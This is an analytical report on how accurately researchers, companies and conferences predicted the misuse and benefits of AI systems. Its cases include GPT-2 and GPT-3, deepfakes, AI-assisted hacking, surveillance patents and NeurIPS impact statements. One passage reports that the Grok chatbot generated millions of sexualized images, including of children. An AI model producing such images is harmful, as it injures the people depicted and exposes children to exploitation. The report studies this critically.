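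One of those obstacles, the need for scientific expertise, may be shrinking. In 2024 Griffin and colleagues wrote that people needed this expertise to use specialized biological models effectively. Two years later Anthropic had Claude, a general-purpose model, run a whole protein design project. Claude operated RFdiffusion3, ESMFold and other specialized programs, and laboratory tests confirmed that its designs worked for 14 of 15 targets (Horsman, 2026, *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*).

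Joe Horsman's main point is that Claude's contribution was to coordinate tools that experts already used, and that people without training in protein design can now coordinate them by typing requests. Some expertise was still necessary, because Anthropic gave Claude very long instructions on how to run such a project. Anthropic published those instructions, so the next user doesn't have to write them. The work also took 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips and laboratory tests that probably cost more than $100,000.

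A reviewer of RFdiffusion in 2022 would have had to foresee that general models would be able to run specialized ones to judge who might eventually use the program. Before releasing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind had worried in general terms about how it might interact with future advances, and this is one such advance. It is still unclear how much it changes the risk. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers lack basic measurements of what biological models can do and how quickly that is changing. Without those measurements, nobody can tell whether the experts who found AlphaFold safe to release, or the scientists who signed the pledge, judged the danger correctly.

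## Predicted and actual misuse of text, image and vision systems

Unlike protein models, text and image generators have a long record of misuse, and several groups wrote down their fears beforehand. These generators are therefore a better test of whether harms are easier to foresee than benefits.

People who tried to predict misuse named most of the broad kinds, but they were much worse at judging which kinds would be common, who would be harmed and when.

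### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse it: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and *phishing* (messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords). It also mentioned "other applications we can't yet anticipate", but this doesn't count as a successful prediction because it could hardly turn out false.

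The staged release of GPT-2 lasted nine months. OpenAI first published a version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Selected partners received the larger versions early to study them. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, could still change its plan to publish the largest one.

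By August 2019, OpenAI considered unskilled attackers a less immediate threat than it had first thought, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI hadn't found anyone doing it. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute did show that GPT-2 could write propaganda for four extremist ideologies after further training.

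OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the largest version. This reasoning has the same weakness as DeepMind's comparison of AlphaFold 3 with existing tools.

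OpenAI may have found no misuse because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth a criminal's time. The delay may also have helped, although the last stage can't have prevented much, because other groups had published larger models before November. Or people may have misused GPT-2 without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts on a website, it would flag 95 of those 100 but also 495 posts by people, so 84% of the flagged posts would be by people. OpenAI agreed that the detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone.

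In August 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the approach as practice, arguing that researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work and that somebody had to create them.

OpenAI could observe misuse much better with GPT-3, which it offered through structured access from June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for misleading political content, especially *influence operations*, in which governments or political groups secretly spread propaganda. It had also prepared for malicious software written with Codex. It caught hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes,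 including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Neither had featured as prominently as influence operations in its first risk assessments.

OpenAI partly predicted medical spam, since it had named spam as a misuse in 2019, but it misjudged how common it would be. The 2019 list less clearly covers racist role-play, as it mentions abusive posts on social media but not private fantasies.

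The misuse that OpenAI caught may also differ from the misuse that took place. Spammers send many similar requests and are probably easy to spot, while a careful propagandist may look like any other writer. So the 2022 account is good evidence that OpenAI had underestimated spam, but weaker evidence that it had overestimated propaganda.

The emphasis on propaganda led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then suggested that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. By 2022 the company thought that short comments, which can make a misleading post look popular, might be the greater risk.

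### Essays, companions and scams

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, added "fraudulent academic essay writing" to the misuses listed in 2019. Participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) also expected changes to how students write essays. ChatGPT appeared two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper. *LLM Harms* (2025), a literature review, cites interviews at nine universities in which 62% of teaching staff had seen assignments written by ChatGPT within a semester of its launch. The figure doesn't measure how many students cheated.

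The prediction of essay fraud is one of the better ones on record, because it names a particular task and kind of fraud. But it was one of six examples in a single sentence, which gave no dates or estimates of scale. A university that read it in 2020 could not have known that essay fraud would matter sooner than "abuse of legal and governmental processes", which was also on the list.

People now also use chatbots as friends and romantic partners. The closest entry in OpenAI's 2019 lists is "more capable dialogue agents", which OpenAI counted as a benefit. Companionship is hard to classify because the same chatbot might comfort one lonely person and make another more isolated. Researchers who list malicious uses and benefits separately can easily leave out a use like this, where nobody intends harm.

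Scams were easier to predict. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cited an experiment in which a program simulated how a conversation might continue and chose its messages to get a particular reply. The paper warned that this technique could make fraud more effective.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam of roughly this kind, very likely run from Cambodia. Social media advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers and automated messages then persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions" on a fake dating site. The criminals also used ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it relied largely on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify their claims.

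The same OpenAI report suggests that the company was right to expect influence operations. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A group linked to Russia generated batches of short comments for social media, the format that OpenAI had begun to worry about in 2022. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI.

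*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company had by then stopped testing models for persuasiveness before release, and relied instead on rules for users and monitoring to deal with political manipulation. One outside safety researcher found the change reasonable because the risk is hard to measure before people use a model. Etzioni, who had doubted the fanfare over GPT-2, called it a mistake given "the increasing persuasive power" of language models. Etzioni's two positions are compatible, since the models of 2025 were far more capable than GPT-2.

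All four of the harms that OpenAI listed in February 2019 have now happened. At least three of the four benefits it listed have also come about, which are writing assistants, better chatbots and translation. The fourth was speech recognition. By August 2019 OpenAI had also named help with programming as a use, two years before it released Codex. These lists don't support the idea that harms are easier to foresee than benefits, although the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI could make its predictions about chatbots and writing assistants come true by building them.

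### Fake pictures and videos

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who opened a Reddit forum in November 2017. Its members used AI to put famous women's faces into pornographic videos. Pornography was the first use of deepfakes, so it did not need to be predicted, but the public debate was mostly about politics and fraud. In October 2019 Henry Ajder of Deeptrace, a company that detected fake videos, complained to Tech Times (2019) that people were forgetting a "very real, very current phenomenon that is harming a lot of women".

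In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 seven months earlier. Of these, 96% were pornographic. On the five pornographic sites whose subjects they analysed, every subject was a woman and 99% worked in entertainment. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, all the sites dedicated to deepfake pornography carried advertising, which Ajder took as a sign that they made money. A year later, Ho and colleagues named only political fakes in their impact statement on diffusion models.

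Deeptrace's count covers videos that anyone could find on the English-speaking internet, and it doesn't measure how much damage they did. In Gabon, a single video contributed to an attempted coup. The president had been out of sight for months after a stroke and looked odd in a New Year's address. Many people declared the video a deepfake, and soldiers cited it when they tried to seize power a week later. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation. People had expected fake videos to deceive the public, but here the suspicion of a deepfake did harm without anyone having to make one.

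Deepfakes also provide a clear example of Bostrom's attention hazard. In June 2019 an anonymous team released DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Four days later a journalist published a critical article about it. So many people then tried to download the program that the website crashed within a day. The team withdrew the program, but copies kept circulating, and the team later sold the original for $30,000.

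Sexual deepfakes have since become much more common. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. The estimate included 23,000 images of children (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). Grok produced these images after the introduction of a one-click editing button.

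The share of deepfakes that is sexual today is less clear. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* (2026) reports that the company Resemble AI found 821 deepfake attacks in news reports from the first half of 2026, and that about one in six was sexual. This share isn't directly comparable with Deeptrace's 96%, because Resemble AI counted attacks and Deeptrace counted videos. The 821 attacks involved about 3.46 million files, and 87% of the files that Resemble AI could trace to a particular tool came from Grok. Since 87% of 3.46 million is about 3 million, the Grok episode in January probably accounts for most of the files, so sexual imagery still dominates when deepfakes are counted by file.

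The victims have changed too. *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* (Fowler) reports a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 44% had seen sexualized AI images. Nearly one in five had made such images or knew someone who had, and the images were often of friends, former partners and classmates. According to Common Sense Media (2026), whose institute ran the survey, almost a quarter had seen such images of themselves or someone they knew.

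A careful observer could have predicted in 2019 that anyone with a social media account could become a victim of deepfakes, because a single photograph was already enough to make one. One service that Deeptrace examined needed 250 photographs of the victim and two days of computing, but DeepNude needed only one photograph and 30 seconds.

Politicians also became targets, but often of sexual images rather than fake speeches. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found links to deepfake pornography for one in fourteen women, compared with one in five hundred men. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found links for about one in six women in the European Parliament. However, only eight members had fake sexual images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their portrait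 or biography beside a link to a "nudifier" app, so the one-in-six figure partly measures how easily someone could make such images.

Fake videos intended to change elections have had less effect than many people feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in a database of AI use in elections in 2024. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making similar material without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most in each of the 39 deceptive cases. During the US election, misleading material made without AI was seven times as common as AI-generated material.

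They argue that people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so producing more of them changes little. They had predicted this before the 2024 elections, and the prediction held up well. But they were judging their own forecast, using a list of known cases that leaves out any fake that fooled everyone. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* agrees that the worst predictions didn't come true, but argues that there is too little data for firm conclusions either way.

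There is also disagreement about why deceptive fakes were rare. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that political consultants and influencers often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, because they fear legal trouble and damage to their reputation. If that is the main reason, deception could become more common wherever those risks shrink. By April 2026, The American Prospect had published an article headlined *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), and most US state laws on deepfakes required only that campaigns disclose their use of AI. Judgments of the predictions' accuracy based on the 2024 elections may therefore not last.

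### Scoring *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

OpenAI's lists had no dates, but Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set a five-year limit in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. After a workshop at Oxford in 2017, they described attacks that existing technology allowed or that seemed plausible by February 2023. They said that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen. Scoring them is still useful because the limit makes it possible to compare two dates.

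The table covers six attacks from the report, based on publicly known cases:

| Attack | By February 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals imitate people's voices | Yes, by 2019 | Yes |
| Fake videos show state leaders saying things they never said | Yes, of Ukraine's president in 2022 | Yes |
| Tailored messages and chatbots win victims' trust | Mainly experiments | Yes, in romance scams |
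| Hackers use AI to choose targets and avoid detection | Mainly experiments | Yes |
| Voters in swing districts receive personalized disinformation | No clear case | No clear case on a large scale |
| An assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot | No | No |

Precision was two out of six (33%) at the end of the five years and four out of six (67%) by December 2026. Choosing a different six of the report's many scenarios would give different percentages, but precision still could not fall over time, as with the hiss-removal method.

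One of the best predictions, not included in the table, came from Brundage and colleagues, who wrote that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. In 2026 OpenAI described criminals in Cambodia who posed as American lawyers and offered to recover money their victims had lost in earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. The prediction would have been useful to a bank or a police force, because bad grammar had been a common warning sign of a scam.

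The scenarios in Brundage and colleagues' paper don't mention sexual deepfakes. Reddit closed the forum where these deepfakes began in the same month that the paper was published. The subject was within the paper's scope, since the paper set out to cover threats to individuals as well as states and described fake videos of political leaders in some detail.

Hacking is the clearest example of how much a prediction's apparent accuracy depends on when it is checked. In early 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. The known examples were experiments by security researchers, such as a program that wrote tempting tweets tailored to each target's interests. Yet 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. Someone checking that prediction in 2018 would have found no public evidence that it was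 right. It was also hard to check, because the traces of an attack often don't show whether a person or a program did the work.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

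Brundage and colleagues foresaw much of this. They expected AI to expand familiar threats by reducing the labour that attacks require. In one of their scenarios, criminals use AI to find software flaws and spread ransomware, which mostly fails against fully updated computers but ruins older phones. A company that dismissed these warnings in February 2023 because five years had passed would have been unprepared less than four years later.

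### Computer vision and surveillance

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied how patents draw on research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures. They collected more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading conference in the field between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025).

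The researchers also hand-labelled a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that cited those papers, according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, movements or the places where they live and work.

With a sample of 100, the true figure for papers could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The study sampled only papers that patents had cited, so the result may not hold for papers that never led to a patent. The field also grew enormously, which could explain much of the fivefold rise. Extracting data about people isn't always surveillance, since a driverless car has to recognize pedestrians to avoid hitting them. A patent shows only that somebody wanted to protect an idea, and many patented inventions never reach a customer.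 Still, the study is unusual in starting from a large collection of papers instead of a few famous cases.

The papers often described such uses in ambiguous language that could hide them. They referred to people as "objects", for example. This may be an innocent habit, because the same program can often detect a person, a bicycle or a dog, and "object" covers all of them. But a non-specialist could read a paper on tracking "objects" through a shopping centre without realizing that the objects were customers.

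Surveillance was a foreseeable use. Brundage and colleagues included governments' use of automated surveillance to suppress dissent among their scenarios, and their report tells a story about police who detain a man because a computer has flagged him as a threat. Recognizing people in a street is also a short technical step from recognizing them in a test video. Polanyi's account of what scientists know doesn't explain why researchers would leave out a use this close to their own experiments.

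### Four kinds of error

The mistakes in these cases fall into four groups:

| Error | What people wrote or expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong harm | GPT-3 would mainly help propagandists | Spammers used it to sell dubious medical products |
| Wrong victim | Deepfakes would threaten politicians and celebrities | Teenagers made them of classmates |
| Wrong date | Attackers would use AI within 12 months (2017 survey) | Britain reported a marked rise in 2026 |
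| No prediction | Vision researchers wrote about detecting "objects" | Companies patented surveillance systems |

A prediction can move from one group to another over time. In 2022 OpenAI seemed to have feared the wrong harm in influence operations, but by 2026 it seemed more to have been wrong about when they would happen. Even then, such campaigns still seemed to depend less on AI than the company had expected.

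Forecasters worried most about damage to elections, governments and public trust, but much of the misuse that followed came from people who wanted money or sexual images, and it hurt private individuals. These motives are very old and were easy to observe. The first deepfakes were pornographic, and spammers had been selling fake cures by email for decades. Ovadya and Whittlestone's steps for voice cloning begin with what criminals already do, and that approach would have ranked the harms here better than imagining the worst a new system could do to a democracy.

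That approach wouldn't have helped much in predicting dates, because the motives for hacking hardly changed between 2018 and 2026, while the models improved enormously. That would have required forecasting how quickly the models would improve, and AlQuraishi's experience with AlphaFold 2 suggests that even specialists do this badly.

Missing predictions are the hardest to interpret. Urbina's team admitted that it had never thought about misuse of its drug-discovery software, but few researchers leave such a clear record. A vision researcher who wrote nothing about surveillance may not have thought of it, may have thought it too obvious to mention, or may have had a sponsor who wanted the work for surveillance.

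## What authors write when asked to predict consequences

Researchers may have thought about a method's uses even if they wrote nothing about them. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering both good and bad consequences for society. Hecht and colleagues had proposed a similar requirement two years earlier. That year's accepted NeurIPS papers contained almost 1,900 of these statements, including one on diffusion models by Ho and colleagues.

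The rule created an unusually good test of authors' foresight. Every statement is dated, so nobody could improve it in hindsight. The statements also come from ordinary papers as well as famous ones, so they provide a base rate, which most collections of success stories lack. But authors were writing for reviewers, colleagues and employers, so they may have left out some predictions.

### The statements of 2020

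Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. NeurIPS had allowed very theoretical papers to state that the requirement wasn't applicable, and about 10% of all papers effectively opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 24% for papers on optimization (methods for finding the best settings of a model), but only 2% for papers on applications. The overall rate depends on how 74 ambiguous short statements are classified, and ranges from 7% if none are counted as opt-outs to 11% if all are.

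Most authors wrote a short paragraph. The median statement was 138 words long, and the longest, in the GPT-3 paper, was 4,337. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the task, and just under half spent less than one.

Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in language papers, even with GPT-3's statement excluded. This is surprising, given how many companies have surveillance patents that build on vision research. The word "surveillance" occurs 79 times in the collection, so at most 79 of the 1,898 statements (4%) used it, though some authors may have described surveillance in other words.

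Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read impact statements in random order and sorted their contents into themes, stopping after 300 because new statements were adding little. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as fake news. Many authors described good qualities of their method, and some never explained what greater efficiency would mean for anyone outside the field.

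The predictions varied enormously in how specific they were. One paper dealt with scores that estimate a person's risk of disease from their genes. Its authors warned that these scores might widen differences in health between groups, because they are more accurate for people of European ancestry, whom most of the underlying studies had recruited. A doctor could act on that warning, and a researcher could check it. A paper on using rewards to train programs was much vaguer. After listing benefits, it added that any such method might have military uses and that "our work is no exception", a claim that would be hard to prove false.

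Two figures from Nanayakkara and colleagues give some idea of how specific the statements were, although the researchers didn't count the specific ones. About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, but this includes people who would benefit and groups as broad as users of social media. Only about 10% mentioned when, and they rarely went beyond distinguishing immediate effects from later ones, so the statements contain almost no information that could be used to measure lead times.

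In 9% of the statements, authors claimed or implied that their work had no foreseeable, harmful or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, authors called their work theoretical but still described possible or indirect consequences. One group thought its results could help engineers design security tools that leak less private information.

### The statements of 2021 and the ethics reviews

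In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the organizers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question on the checklist was whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. This discussion could go anywhere in the paper but, unlike the 2020 statements, counted towards the page limit.

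Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for such discussions and read a random sample of 231:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Statement compulsory | Statement optional, checklist compulsory |
| Accepted papers | 1,898 | 2,334 |
| Papers with a statement | 90% | 33% |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words (in the main text) |
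| Statements claiming that theory has no impact | 9% | 7.8% |

The requirement clearly affected how many authors wrote something. The last row is less informative than it looks, because many theorists who expected no impact probably wrote nothing in 2021.

Although NeurIPS had asked about harms in 2021, 36% of the sampled statements discussed benefits, and some discussed only benefits. About 14% mentioned malicious users. Liu and colleagues noticed that authors repeatedly mentioned the same few misuses, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. One paper mentioned biochemical weapons. They suggest that authors should also consider harm done by people with good intentions.

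Authors often placed the responsibility for harm elsewhere. Some left it to the engineers who would apply the method, and others argued that their paper's dangers were common to the whole field and that it added no new ones. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and about 2% had put one into practice.

In 2020, NeurIPS also sent 13 of its more than 9,000 submissions to ethics advisers, according to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Ordinary reviewers had both flagged and liked these papers. The organizers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data. It is unclear whether the four were rejected on ethical grounds alone, since Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS didn't allow this until 2021.

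In 2021 at least 265 papers received ethics reviews. Liu and colleagues could read only the 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers. The reviews of the other 215 papers, all rejected, were private, so the worst cases may be missing from their sample.

Some ethics reviewers made more specific predictions than authors usually did. One paper described how to identify a person from a few of their decisions, and a reviewer pointed out that marketers and the police would probably want this. Another reviewer warned that racists could use software that changes one voice into another to harass people. About half of the 96 reviews asked authors to identify or discuss a problem more fully, and 27% recommended steps to reduce harm. Only 6 suggested removing anything from a paper. When authors replied, they generally agreed to at least some changes, but the organizers checked the changes only for papers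 they had accepted conditionally.

These reviewers saw only papers that somebody had already flagged. Their predictions suggest that a second reader with different training can add something, but they don't show how well such readers would predict the consequences of an ordinary optimization paper.

### Why so many statements were weak

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American universities. All did applied research that could lead to systems for the public, and nine had already released one, so they had more reason than most to think about consequences. They generally agreed that doing so was important but rarely did it. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal method and the pressure to make rapid progress and publish. Twenty interviews can't show how common these obstacles are, but the findings are consistent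 with the survey in which authors spent little time on their statements.

Do and colleagues also distinguish unintended from unanticipated consequences, since a researcher may foresee a harm without intending it. They cite critics who think people call easily foreseeable harms "unintended" to avoid responsibility for them. The distinction matters to a hazard reviewer because a researcher who foresaw a harm needs a reason to disclose it, while one who didn't needs help finding it.

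Prunkl and colleagues suggested reasons of both kinds, mostly by comparing the NeurIPS rule with older ones in medicine and research funding. Authors had deadlines to meet and little to gain from a careful statement. They were used to emphasizing benefits, and might choose small risks that didn't threaten their own interests or their employer's. NeurIPS had given them little guidance and hadn't explained clearly what the statements were for. The task is also hard, because a basic method may have many applications, each with its own effects on society, and computer scientists have rarely studied how to predict those effects.

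Opt-outs were less common among papers written entirely by company researchers (7%) than among those written entirely by academics (11%). These rates don't support the plausible idea that commercial interests discourage disclosure. However, the company figure comes from only eight opt-outs, and company researchers can write a statement that avoids anything embarrassing.

An earlier British experiment suggests that working with specialists from other disciplines might help researchers predict consequences. A public funding body asked nanotechnology researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects, including risks to society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, some said they had felt "out of their depth". According to Prunkl and colleagues, the applicants who considered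 larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects. The drug designers in Urbina's team likewise recognized the danger of their software only after disarmament experts asked them about it.

In a blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman calls many of the statements "fairly vacuous". Hullman, who worked on both studies that Nanayakkara led or co-led, thinks it is contradictory to treat consequences as hard to see yet expect people who have never considered them to describe them well. Hullman suggests that authors cite existing critical research on similar methods, as they already do for technical work. One reader objected that authors would copy the same few citations from each other every year. That seems likely in crowded fields, and there may be no critical research to cite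 for a truly new method.

### The current checklist and its exemption

The NeurIPS handbook for authors (2026) still requires the checklist but not a separate section on broader impacts. Authors now answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and add a short justification.

In the guidance printed with the question, NeurIPS tells authors to consider harms from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. But it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and asks authors to point out a harm only if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, a paper that improves the quality of image generators may reasonably mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic method for optimizing neural networks needn't mention that it could help people train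 deepfake generators faster.

The two examples differ in how many steps separate the paper from the harm, but the number of steps is a poor measure of the amount of harm. An optimizer that halves the cost of training could help more deepfake makers than a slight improvement in picture quality would.

The wording is also inconsistent. NeurIPS defines "not applicable" to mean that the work has no impact on society, but in the optimizer example it accepts that there could be an impact and only excuses authors from describing it. Strictly, these authors should answer "no" and explain why they left the subject out. In its broader Code of Ethics, NeurIPS tells researchers to consider any foreseeable situation in which people could use their technology to injure or kill, including through side effects and misuse, and makes no exception for generic methods.

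Three papers from 2026 that include the checklist illustrate how authors interpret it, but they can't show how common each kind of answer is.

In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) train a small program to adjust how a diffusion model removes noise. On one standard set of images, this took up to 18 times less computation than searching for good settings by trial and error. When asked about the work's consequences, they answered "not applicable", saying the work is foundational. In the same answer, they acknowledged that better image generators could make deepfakes easier, but argued that this concern was "not specific to this contribution". However, NeurIPS gives better image generators as its example of something worth mentioning.

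The exemption more closely fits *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026). Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain learns. Oliviers and colleagues show mathematically why, in simple networks, predictive coding can learn from fewer examples than backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks. They answered that the work has no impact on society because it studies "models and datasets that are not appropriate for modern applications". That describes the experiments reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about how the method might later be used, since Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues could have given the same answer about diffusion models in 2015.

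Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, tested whether AI agents could improve scientific models without human help. They answered "yes" to the question about consequences, and their main worry was that people could transfer stronger versions of such agents to "less benign domains". They didn't name any of these domains, although their tests included chemistry and protein tasks. Those who answered "not applicable" named a more specific harm.

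#### Is the exemption a good idea?

The best argument for the exemption is that compulsory answers about generic methods would be empty. If every optimizer paper contained a warning about deepfakes, the warning wouldn't help anyone tell a dangerous paper from a harmless one. It would also use up the attention that Nordmann wanted ethicists to save for real problems. Authors can give an empty answer at ICML, another large AI conference, which requires a statement but, as Hullman reports, offers a ready-made one. It mentions many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

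The argument against exempting research without a direct path to harm is that generic methods spread most widely. The 2015 diffusion paper named no uses, yet its method spread to several fields. The exemption would probably have covered that paper, so authors would not have to answer the question about consequences in the cases where they have most often failed to answer it. The exemption also would not address misuse that depends on combining two papers. A NeurIPS ethics reviewer took this side in 2021, writing that a "very 'upstream'" paper would still have benefited from some discussion of its possible applications.

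Both arguments can be right, because the first is about what authors can usefully write and the second is about where important uses come from. A paper on an optimizer will probably mention deepfakes if it has to discuss harm to society. A narrower question might work better, such as which other fields have data of the same form, or what the method makes cheaper. In 2017, the question about data could have led somebody from sentences to protein sequences. This is only a guess, since none of these studies compared different questions.

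### Did the predictions come true?

These analyses evaluate what authors wrote, but none of them checks whether the predicted consequences happened. A statement that identifies who might be harmed and proposes a remedy can seem thoughtful and still be wrong. In 2021, Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether writing the statements had led anyone to change their research.

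Two of the 1,898 statements, those in the GPT-3 and diffusion papers, can be roughly checked against later events, and each named at least one misuse that later happened. These two are a poor guide to the other 1,896, because both papers were unusually influential and both dealt with text or images, which people had already misused.

Six years later, someone could test these predictions properly by drawing a random sample of the statements, having a reader who doesn't know what happened next list the uses and harms in each, and then searching for what people did with the methods. Many predictions would be impossible to score because they name no particular use, and most of the rest would have no deadline. Even so, it would be useful to know what share could be scored, because that share limits how much a hazard reviewer could learn from statements like these.

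A reader of Hullman's post proposed a different test, in which NeurIPS would exempt a random half of papers from the statement requirement and compare the two halves' effects on society a year later. This would measure whether writing a statement changes what researchers do, and it could show a benefit even if their predictions were poor. A year is probably too short, though, since serious misuse of diffusion models did not begin until seven years after the first paper on them.

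## How well peer reviewers and funders pick research that spreads

Authors lose little if they describe the consequences of their work badly. Reviewers and funders have more at stake, because they decide which papers get attention and which projects get money. They seldom have to name a use, so their choices mostly test whether people can tell that a piece of research will matter at all, which is a weaker kind of foresight.

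### Two committees judge the same papers

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that went through the whole process:

| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
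| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, had guessed 25% and 20% before seeing the results. The disagreement rate looks low partly because both committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on many rejections by chance. Finley's tornado forecasts looked good for the same reason. The second committee accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that the first accepted, about half.

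NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it was more than five times as large. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. On average each committee accepted 22.7%. If both had drawn lots at that rate, the share of papers with one acceptance and one rejection would have been

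2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 0.351

or 35.1%. Real reviewers therefore removed about a third of the disagreement that lots would have produced. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the papers that had divided the committees, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The two committees also reached opposite, unanimous decisions on 24 papers.

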